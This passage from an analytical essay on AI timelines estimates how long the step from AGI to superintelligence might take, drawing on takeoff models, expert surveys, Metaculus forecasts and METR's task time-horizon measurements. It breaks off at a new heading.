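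Ord also notes that these models mostly describe an explosion in efficiency, which gives a company more AI researchers of the same ability. Five hundred times as many human-level researchers may or may not amount to a superintelligence. He considers the model a lower bound, because the researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. But nobody knows how many doublings separate AGI from superintelligence, so the equation alone can't give a date.

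### What forecasters have estimated

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2014), by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, reports a survey of 170 respondents conducted in 2012 and 2013. The survey asked them to assume that human-level machine intelligence exists and estimate how soon afterwards machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within 30. The 29 respondents from a list of the most-cited AI researchers gave lower medians of 5% and 50%.

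Respondents gave these answers long before there was any evidence about AI doing AI research. The starting point was also easier to reach than AGI, because Müller and Bostrom counted a machine as human-level once it could do most professions as well as a typical human. Part of the 30 years might therefore cover the progress from that level to AGI. Still, the survey is the best support for a long last stage, since that small expert group put half of its probability beyond 30 years.

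In 2023 Tom Davidson published a much more detailed model, *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*. It combines computing power and better algorithms into a single quantity, and assumes that AI can do a larger share of cognitive tasks as that quantity grows. In the model, this automation then speeds up research on chips and algorithms. Davidson measured takeoff from when AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to when it could do all of them. He gave a 50% chance that this would take less than three years and an 80% chance that it would take less than ten.

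He thought superintelligence would probably follow AGI within a year, unless people deliberately slowed down. The last stage is so short in his model because AI does most of the research for some time before it can do everything, so much of the acceleration happens earlier. The figures predate the evidence on AI research agents, but his point about the order of events still holds.

In a 2025 paper for the research group Forethought, Davidson and Daniel Eth argued that once AI had fully automated AI research, software progress alone could plausibly make AI advance faster and faster, even if nobody built any more or better chips. Davidson and Tom Houlden then estimated about a 60% chance that this would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

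Another Forethought essay distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own progress, through software, chip design and chip production. The last two are slower because people have to build factories and make the chips. They matter to a long forecast because they could restart an acceleration after the easy software improvements have been made.

The AI Futures Project breaks the period into stages. Its April 2025 takeoff forecast started from a "superhuman coder", which had much the same role as the automated coder in the group's later model. For each stage, the forecasters estimated how long the work would take without AI, and then how much AI would speed it up. The last column gives the resulting length of each stage, assuming that the speed-up grows by a steady percentage with each year's worth of progress.

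| Stage | Length if only people did the research | Speed-up during the stage | Length with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | 5 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence in all cognitive fields | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 2 months |

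The stages take about ten months in all, close to the AI Futures Project's own estimate of about a year. Without AI's help, they would take 118 years. The group therefore agrees with people who think a century of research is left, but it thinks AI will do that research in a year. Anyone who accepts the estimates for research without AI but rejects the speed-ups should expect a very long takeoff.

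The human-only figures are also extremely uncertain. The 80% range for the last stage alone ran from less than three years to a thousand years, and probably no one can estimate much more precisely how long people would take to build a superintelligence.

### Why the last stage might be slow

Twenty million AI researchers would still have to share the same chips for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing for experiments and other development work, and 10% for the final training runs of its models. Without more chips, extra researchers could choose their experiments more carefully, but at some point they would have to wait for results.

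How much this matters depends on whether small experiments are enough. If researchers can test an idea on a small model and predict how it will work in a large one, they can make progress without many more chips. Chan and colleagues say the limited data available suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow along with the largest models. More efficient algorithms don't remove this limit, because they reduce the computing power each experiment needs but also let developers train frontier models that are larger in the same proportion. Whether small experiments are enough is the most important open question about the last stage, and AI companies could do a great deal to settle it by publishing how they use their computing power.

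Diminishing returns are easier to see in the NanoGPT speedrun, where volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that they made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement had taken about 16 hours of human work, mostly on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a highly optimised version, and they improved it very little. A company training a new kind of model would presumably have more easy improvements available, but an AI that takes over mature research will often start with something similarly optimised.

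AI may also improve some parts of a system much more than others, and Amdahl's law then limits the gain. If two necessary processes each use half the computing power in training, making one of them a hundred times more efficient doesn't quite double the efficiency of the whole. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts, where progress speeds up for a while and then stalls until AI can improve the other part.

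A shortage of data could also slow progress. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, according to research that Chan and colleagues cite, and people can't easily write demonstrations for a system that is better than they are. In mathematics and programming, AI systems get around this by attempting problems and checking the answers. An AI researcher can similarly test whether a change to an algorithm works. In biology, however, checking an answer may require an experiment that takes months.

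The best argument for a long last stage seems to be that AI research is only one of the many fields in which a superintelligence has to outdo people. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones didn't. A company might then have a system that was vastly better than people at AI research but worse than a good manager at running a hospital, because nobody had found a way to train it for that job.

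However, a superintelligence only has to be better than people, and people have to wait for experiments too. An AI could become a far better cancer specialist than any human by making better use of existing evidence, without running new trials. The need for physical testing would delay a cure more than it would delay the AI's reaching that level of expertise. The same system could also be much better at learning from few examples, since that would be one of the goals of automated AI research.

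Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at frontier companies. Company staff know more about what their systems can do, but they also have a stronger motive to believe in them.

### AI doing AI research in 2026

People can now compare these arguments with developments inside AI companies, although most of the figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. It also says that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", with only high-level human supervision, rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of this work Claude led.

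OpenAI says that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than its human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

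According to *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, some observers see this kind of evidence as the early stages of Good's feedback loop. Others see a more ordinary advance, like the move from machine code to modern programming languages, which made programmers much more productive without causing an intelligence explosion.

The figures so far fit either reading. Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. Even if the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would still take 74% as long, making it only about 1.35 times as fast. A twofold acceleration would require AI to remove half of the time, and some of that time is spent waiting for experiments. The rate at which Claude's share of the work is rising is better evidence for a short takeoff than its current level.

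Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%.

To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of that period. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, whereas 15% a point would have required a gain of more than ninefold. The authors conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", though it appears to be strengthening.

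The fourfold figure is self-reported, and the authors think it is very likely too high. It also covers only people's work, but research depends on computing power too. Both problems make the true figure lower than 9%. The 15% threshold is also uncertain. It assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but one of the paper's other estimates is tenfold. Using tenfold, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. In a note for METR (2026), two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

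Chan and colleagues are more worried, but they agree that productivity gains haven't yet reached the level needed for an explosion. Their calculation is about what happens after AI has taken over all AI research, whereas the 9% is for a period when people still did most of it. Feedback could easily be too weak now and strong enough later. Whitfill co-wrote both the estimates of *r* and the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, so the two papers aren't independent. Several researchers on both sides also caution that there is little data.

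The evidence from 2026 shows that people no longer do all AI research themselves, even before AGI. This doesn't mean that an intelligence explosion has begun, but it makes it hard to argue that people will do all the research at their old speed between AGI and superintelligence. That stage will be long only if there is a bottleneck that AI can't relieve, or if people decide to slow down.

### Adding the last stage to 2045

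Suppose AGI arrives in 2045 and nine doublings are then enough to reach superintelligence. The first two rows use the cases on either side of the growth threshold. The third uses the 30 years from Müller and Bostrom's survey, and the last adds up the AI Futures Project's human-only estimates from the superhuman AI researcher onwards.

| Last stage | Length | Superintelligence arrives | Years from 2026 |
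|---|---|---|---|
| Above the growth threshold | 17 months | 2046 | 20 |
| Below the growth threshold | 12.5 years | 2057 | 31 |
| Survey's longer period | 30 years | 2075 | 49 |
| No speed-up from AI | 114 years | 2159 | 133 |

If AGI arrives in 2045, superintelligence will be 50 to 100 years away only if the transition between them takes 31 to 81 years. Even in the 50-year case, the transition would account for more than half the time. The survey's respondents as a whole gave a transition that long at most about a one-in-four chance. The most-cited researchers gave it about an even chance, but they answered more than a decade ago.

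The stage could last that long if AGI were so expensive to run that a company could afford only a few copies, though computing would probably get cheaper over thirty years. It could also last that long if progress required experiments on ever-larger models, and shortages of power or money stopped companies from building the computers. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Governments might also forbid the research. A lasting ban is probably the easiest way to imagine a gap of several decades, but a forecaster who relies on one should say that the forecast depends on a political prediction.

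The stages might also happen in a different order. AI could take over AI research in the 2030s and still not reach AGI until 2045 because it lacks some broad ability, such as learning on the job. Much of the acceleration would then happen before 2045, and a system that gained the missing ability might already exceed people in most other fields, so the step from AGI to superintelligence would be very short. For AGI to arrive in 2045 and superintelligence in 2090, most of the difficulty would have to lie in going beyond human level, and it isn't clear why it would.

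A forecaster can allow for both possibilities without averaging them. Suppose the last stage has an 80% chance of taking a year and a half and a 20% chance of taking 40 years. The average is about nine years, which would put superintelligence in 2054, a date that matches neither possibility. It would be better to report that superintelligence will probably arrive around 2046, with a one-in-five chance that it takes until 2085.

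## Checking the date against expert surveys and forecasting panels

A forecaster who has added up the stages can compare the total with other informed people's forecasts. Counting from 2026, a horizon of 50 to 100 years means 2076 to 2126. Most recent surveys and panels give earlier dates, although nearly all of them ask about human-level AI rather than superintelligence. The main exception is the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which researchers gave a date 69 years later when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks.

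### How a survey produces a date

In October 2023, AI Impacts tried to contact everyone who had published the year before at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 18,459 of the email addresses worked and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%. AI Impacts offered $50 for taking part and kept the invitation vague so that people's opinions about AI would have little effect on whether they replied.

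Respondents to the HLMI question must assume that science continues without major disruption. Someone who expects a world war in the 2030s has to set that aside, so their answer may be earlier than the date they actually expect.

AI Impacts asked the question in two ways. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The two versions produced very different dates, although they ought to measure the same beliefs. The median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years in the first group, while the median probability in the second group reached 50% only at 40 years.

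After AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers, the two groups' dates were 17 and 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they weight them equally. The published median of 2047 therefore falls between about 2040 and 2057, and a reader with reason to trust one version more would reasonably move the date toward that version's result.

The choice of curve matters less. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to each person's three answers, but the distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't match all three. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) describes a respondent who gave something a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, while the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. But when he used curves that matched every answer exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed.

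Grace and colleagues combine the curves by averaging everyone's probabilities for each year, and the median date is the year in which that average reaches 50%. Averaging the dates themselves would give a useless figure, because some people answered "never", which AI Impacts records as 100 million years. Among respondents who gave dates for full automation of labour, the average time to a 50% chance was about 784,000 years.

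Adamczewski prefers to take the median probability for each year, though he has very little confidence that this is better. Suppose five researchers give full automation a 0%, 2%, 5%, 90% and 98% chance by 2080. The average is 39% and the median is 5%. If they give it 5%, 60%, 95%, 100% and 100% by 2200, the average is 72% and the median is 95%. The real answers are about as divided. For 2080 and 2100, he found one large group of respondents near 0% and another near 100%. A combined date around the end of the century therefore doesn't mean many people expect full automation then.

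### The AI Impacts dates since 2016

AI Impacts has run the survey four times with nearly identical questions.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The first row comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The HLMI date barely changed over the next six years. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 37 years, which a later correction to the analysis changed to 38.

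A separate survey in late 2019 found no move towards earlier dates either. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that respondents gave human-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2060. The researchers also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, and this group's date moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was small and the change wasn't statistically significant, but the result gives no sign that AI researchers were starting to expect it sooner before ChatGPT.

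The HLMI date in the 2023 survey was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, which was held fourteen months before. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two. AI Impacts also invited authors from four more venues in 2023, but authors from the original two gave much the same answers as the others, so the new respondents don't explain the change.

Forecasts for specific tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, respondents gave earlier dates for 21 and later dates for 11, and the average change was one year. Part of this difference is unavoidable, since a task expected within eight years can't move 13 years closer. But the difference also suggests that respondents didn't base their HLMI dates on how quickly particular tasks were becoming possible.

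AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, or about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. These respondents thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 18 years away, compared with 45 years for the respondents of 2016.

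Those answers were almost two years old by October 2026 and predated most of the evidence about AI doing AI research. The date moved earlier in each of the last two surveys, so a survey taken now would probably give a date before 2042.

### Tasks and occupations

The best evidence for a long horizon in these surveys is the forecast for full automation of labour. The 2023 median is 2116, or 90 years from 2026, and the 2024 median is 2098, or 72 years from 2026.

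Full automation of labour should arrive no later than HLMI. If an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asks whether respondents really expect jobs to stay unautomated for generations after such machines exist, even while AI does the AI research. No individual necessarily believes this, because AI Impacts assigned its questions at random. But random samples of the same group of researchers shouldn't differ by 69 years on two questions that mean almost the same thing.

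Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. One is that only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. This probably explains at most a small part of the gap. The 2023 forecast gives HLMI an 80% chance by 2110. To lower that to about 50%, respondents would have to put the chance of a disaster severe enough to delay HLMI past 2110 at nearly 40%.

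Question order is a more plausible explanation. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just imagined a machine dealing with unexpected bleeding during an operation has a concrete obstacle in mind, while the HLMI question doesn't prompt people to think of any.

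Breaking a job into tasks may have the opposite effect. A doctor reads scans, writes letters and chooses doses, and each of these sounds manageable on its own. People easily forget the work of connecting them, such as noticing that a scan doesn't fit what the patient said a week ago. The phrase "every task" may also make people think of short, self-contained exercises, which AI already does well.

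If that is what happened, the HLMI date could be too early, rather than the occupations date too late. A defender of the long horizon can reasonably argue that concrete examples made people think harder, so their later date deserves more trust. But the examples respondents chose weaken this argument. When they named an occupation likely to be among the last automated, they chose computing and mathematics most often (91 answers), ahead of science (77) and healthcare (56). AI has since advanced especially fast in computing and mathematics. AI researchers may understand the difficulties of their own work better than those of other people's work.

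Respondents may also have interpreted the questions differently. Some might have taken "occupations" to include physical work and "tasks" to mean mental work. Others might have given the date when employers would actually replace people, although the question told them not to. In either case, the late date would be weak evidence that superintelligence is far off, because the first superintelligent system needn't have a body or replace any workers.

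The exact year of 2116 also depends on the curves. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for probabilities 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and the last of those years was 2073. Their median answer for 2073 was 10%, so the date at which their forecasts reach 50% comes from extending a curve well beyond their answers. The other half gave the date by which they saw an even chance, and their median answer was 70 years, or 2093. This is earlier than 2116 but still well within the 50-to-100-year range, so curve-fitting didn't create the long horizon.

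Adamczewski thinks the two questions are different ways of asking about one event, so he combines the answers. Weighting the questions equally gives a median of 2073, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He combines them partly because a survey with two headline dates lets people choose the one they like. He found seven academic papers that quoted either date from the 2023 survey. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

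The combined median is 2073, which is 47 years from 2026 and just short of the 50-to-100-year range. The survey that produced the 2047 figure can therefore support a date 26 years later. But combining the answers makes sense only if the respondents had the same event in mind. If one group was thinking about robots and the other wasn't, 2073 isn't the expected date of either event. AI Impacts could test this by giving both groups the same assumption about science and asking half of each group about specific occupations first.

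### Who answers

AI Impacts' *FAQ* cites an analysis suggesting that a response rate of about 10% is normal for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people, so a rate of 10% or 15% may not be unusually low. A low rate biases the result only if the people who reply hold different views from those who don't.

AI Impacts checked for non-response bias in 2023 by looking up details of people who hadn't replied. Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as researchers overall, and those who did expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than people from other regions. Correcting for their lower response rate would make the median forecast slightly earlier. Women were also less likely to reply, but they made up only about a tenth of the people contacted, so this can't have changed the results much.

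Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. Including more of these staff would probably make the survey's date earlier.

People who already work on general intelligence can make a survey's dates earlier if they are especially keen to answer. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that the largest group in Müller and Bostrom's survey, 72 people from a conference on AGI, was the most enthusiastic about answering and typically gave earlier dates than the rest. The survey's respondents as a whole gave high-level machine intelligence a 90% chance of arriving by 2075, the year before the 50-to-100-year range begins.

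A group made up only of famous people can still give late dates. For his 2018 book *Architects of Intelligence*, the writer Martin Ford asked leading figures in AI for the year by which AGI would have at least a 50% chance of existing. Eighteen answered, and the average was 2099, or 73 years from 2026. The earliest date was 2029, from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and the latest was 2200, from Rodney Brooks.

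Ford's result is the clearest published support for a long horizon from people at the top of the field. But it is an average of eighteen dates, so a single late answer has a large effect. Without Brooks's answer, the average would be about 2093. The result is also eight years old, and the AI Impacts surveys show how much opinion has changed since then. Some of Ford's interviewees have probably changed their minds too.

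*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes a 1972 poll at a London lecture series where most respondents thought that something like human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away. Someone who says "at least 50 years" today is choosing the same round number 54 years later. The number may be right this time, but people could also mean that they can't see how anyone would build such a machine.

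### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

AI Impacts contacts a new set of authors for each survey. The Forecasting Research Institute returns to the same panel, so it can see whether individuals change their minds. Its experts include economists, policy researchers, AI scientists and people from industry, and the superforecasters answer the same questions.

In the survey of April and May 2026, the superforecasters' median date for AGI was 2047, and the experts' was 2050. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the superforecasters also considered 80% likely. Without that condition, the experts' date is about 2057.

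The superforecasters' date was slightly earlier than the experts'. This comparison is a useful check on whether early dates come from AI specialists overestimating the importance of their own field. The superforecasters also expected faster progress in the near term: their median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts.

It's harder to explain why the panel expects AGI later than the AI Impacts respondents expect HLMI. HLMI sounds harder to build, since it includes physical work and has a stricter limit on cost. The AI Impacts respondents also answered more than a year earlier, when AI was less capable. Yet their median was 2042, eight years before the experts' conditional date and about 15 years before the unconditional one.

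The Institute's higher standard of performance and its requirement that the system be for sale could account for a few years of the difference. The rest probably comes from who the respondents are and how the question is worded. Adding or subtracting a few years to convert one group's date to another definition is therefore likely to give the wrong date.

The question of whether most of the panel will agree that AGI exists will eventually have a definite answer, but questions of this kind can cause confusion. The Institute corrected its report on an earlier one, according to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum. Experts had predicted that 23% of panellists would say a scenario of rapid progress best matched the state of AI in 2030, but the report had presented this as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen.

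Those are different claims. If I were sure that progress would be moderate, but also sure that a quarter of the panel would call it rapid, I would answer 25% to the first question and 0% to the second. The AGI question is less vulnerable to this problem because its answer is the probability of a majority.

The panel's opinions have moved in the same direction as the AI Impacts dates, but more slowly. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters predicted how much AI would affect society by 2040. They used a ten-point scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose by 0.20 points and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Most people's answers changed by no more than a point, a modest revision for a year of rapid progress.

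### Metaculus

Metaculus has two long-running questions about general AI. The easier one requires a single system to pass a text-based Turing test, do well on a test of ambiguous pronouns and on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The harder one requires a system to pass a longer Turing test with determined questioners, do well in many academic subjects and in programming, and control a robot well enough to assemble a complicated model car.

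The Metaculus question list of July 2026 gave a combined prediction of August 2028 for the easier system and October 2032 for the harder one. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts of this kind have fallen from about 50 years away to about five, even when the criteria include robotics. These forecasts once matched the lower end of the 50-to-100-year range, but they no longer do.

Both checklists require far less than superintelligence, or even HLMI. A system could pass every test on the harder list and still be unable to run a business or plan a hospital ward. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2080 could consistently accept both Metaculus dates if they think most of the difficulty comes after a system passes these tests. The forecasts are also easy to misuse because the question titles call the systems "general AI", and few people who quote the dates mention specific tests such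 as assembling a model car.

### Estimates for superintelligence

The 50-to-100-year forecast is for superintelligence, so a forecaster has to add some years to most of these dates to compare them with it. In 2023 AI Impacts asked how likely AI was to be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI, and within 30 years. The median answers were 10% and 60%. If the probability rises evenly between those points, it reaches 50% about 24 years after HLMI.

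Adding 24 years to the 2023 survey's HLMI date of 2047 gives 2071, which is 45 years from 2026. Adding them to the 2024 date of 2042 gives 2066. Adding medians gives only a rough estimate, but the results are much closer to the 50-to-100-year horizon than the HLMI dates alone. A defender of that horizon can fairly say that AI researchers' own answers imply a wait of 40 to 45 years.

I put less weight on the 24 years than on the HLMI dates. Respondents had given almost the same answers in 2016 and 2022, so the progress that changed their minds about HLMI had no visible effect on what they expected to happen after it. They also gave an 80% chance that technological progress would become explosive within 30 years of HLMI. It would be odd for AI to cause an explosion in technology and then take decades to become much better than people.

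The October 2026 poll by Cybernews asked about superintelligence, which it defined as a system that considerably outperforms the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields. Playtech reports that 5.9% of respondents thought it already existed, 20.6% expected it in six to ten years, and 12.7% thought it would take more than 25 years. So at most about one respondent in eight gave an answer compatible with 50 to 100 years, apart from any who think superintelligence will never arrive.

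Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% of the same researchers thought superintelligence would require a technological breakthrough, and more than half thought AGI would too. Few of them expect to wait decades, though defenders of a long timeline often assume that needing a new idea means waiting that long.

In the poll, 46.6% of respondents said AGI already existed or would arrive within two years, and another 19.4% said three to five years, which puts the median answer in the three-to-five-year group. The poll is weak evidence for any exact figure, since it covers only 103 people and a media company ran it. Respondents who think AGI already exists also mean something different by the term than those who think it can't be built.

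### Which sources support the long horizon

The table counts from 2026 in every case, including for surveys taken earlier. Ford's figure is an average instead of a median.

| Source | Endpoint | Condition | Median date | Years from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford's interviews, 2018 | AGI | None | 2099 | 73 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | HLMI | Science continues without major disruption | 2047 | 21 |
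| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Full automation of labour | None | 2116 | 90 |
| Adamczewski, using the 2023 answers | HLMI and full automation combined | Applies to the HLMI answers only | 2073 | 47 |
| 2023 HLMI date plus 24 years | AI vastly better than people at all professions | Science continues without major disruption | About 2071 | 45 |
| AI Impacts' 2024 survey, in Portfolio | HLMI | Science continues without major disruption | 2042 | 16 |
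| AI Impacts' 2024 survey, in Portfolio | Full automation of labour | None | 2098 | 72 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI for non-physical work | Arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 24 |
| The same experts, overall | AGI for non-physical work | None | About 2057 | 31 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI for non-physical work | Arrives before 2100 | 2047 | 21 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Easier checklist | None | 2028 | 2 |
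| Metaculus, July 2026 | Harder checklist, including robotics | None | 2032 | 6 |
| Cybernews, in Playtech | AGI | None | 2029–2031 | 3–5 |

Only Ford's interviews and the two forecasts for full automation of labour reach 50 to 100 years. Ford's respondents answered in 2018, before language models changed many researchers' expectations, and a few very late dates raised their average. The full automation forecasts are more recent and come from many more people. They are for human-level ability, and if most of the respondents had that in mind, superintelligence could come later still. But when AI Impacts asked the same population about tasks instead of jobs, the dates they gave were 56 to 69 years earlier. A forecaster who uses the survey to support the long horizon has to argue that people judge AI better when they think about whole jobs, and that the respondents weren't just thinking about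 robotics or slow adoption by employers.

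## Checking the date against measured trends

Surveys record what people believe about AI progress. A trend-based forecast starts from something people have measured, so a reader can check both the measurement and the arithmetic. The forecaster chooses a series, works out how fast it is growing, and decides what value would mark a milestone. The earlier formula, for going from *H* to a threshold *T* at *d* months per doubling, gives the time to that milestone. Getting from there to the endpoint takes another *g* months, so the total is:

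*d* × log₂(*T*/*H*) + *g* months

Anyone who reads a date for AGI straight off a chart has set *g* to zero, usually without saying so.

### How METR measures task length

Forecasters argue about METR's time horizon more than any other series. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score each one. To measure a task's length, METR usually pays skilled people to do it as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person finishes in an hour and another in four hours, the task counts as two hours long.

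These people have about five years' experience on average but start with no knowledge of the project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

METR runs each AI agent on every task several times and fits a curve to the results. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the curve predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. That is equivalent to:

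chance of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*H*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *k* is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *H* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which that chance is one half. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an early version of METR's paper, reports that 80% horizons are about five times shorter than 50% horizons, which makes *k* about 0.86. On that curve, a model with a 12-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing a 2.4-hour task and a 23% chance of completing a 48-hour task.

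A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which was about GPT-5's horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

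### The series up to 2026

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from the larger set of tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January. The set grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The choice of tasks affects the measured horizon, since GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes on the old set. In March, METR (2026) also corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

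Changes like these barely affect the date in a long-range forecast. The jump in GPT-5's horizon equals about 0.6 of a doubling, or less than three months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because the best models complete too many of the long ones. When a model rarely fails, it is hard to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%, and small choices in the analysis can change the estimate a lot. Even for Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval was 2.3 times the central estimate. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged task set as nearly saturated. The 12-hour figure is therefore a safer starting point than the figure for Mythos Preview, though it is also imprecise.

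METR published an update on 20 November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgment.

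### How fast the horizon doubles

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the current version of METR's paper, gives a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. In its January 2026 update, METR put it at 196 days for the whole series but only 89 days for models since 2024. Dror Poleg's dashboard *Old/New*, which uses METR's results file, gives about 129 days since 2023. The estimates range from three to seven months mostly because they cover different years.

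ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in METR's human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error in the human times could make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Such an error matters less to a forecaster than an error in the doubling time would, because it shifts a date by only five months if horizons double every four months. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR happened to give its harder tasks to more skilled people.

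Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so growth in 2023 and 2024 probably looks faster than it was. But after it, the horizon rose about twelvefold in the year to Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every three and a half months or less.

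Other measures give different doubling times. *WeirdML Time Horizons* finds about five months on a different benchmark, using a language model's estimates of how long people would take. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* finds 1.9 months for the task length at which an AI stops being more reliable than the people METR hired. The second figure is a poor basis for a forecast because it depends on how often those people failed, and METR gives those failure rates little weight.

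Four months is a reasonable value to try for a forecaster who thinks the recent pace will last, and seven months for one who expects a return to the long-run average.

### From 12 hours to a working year

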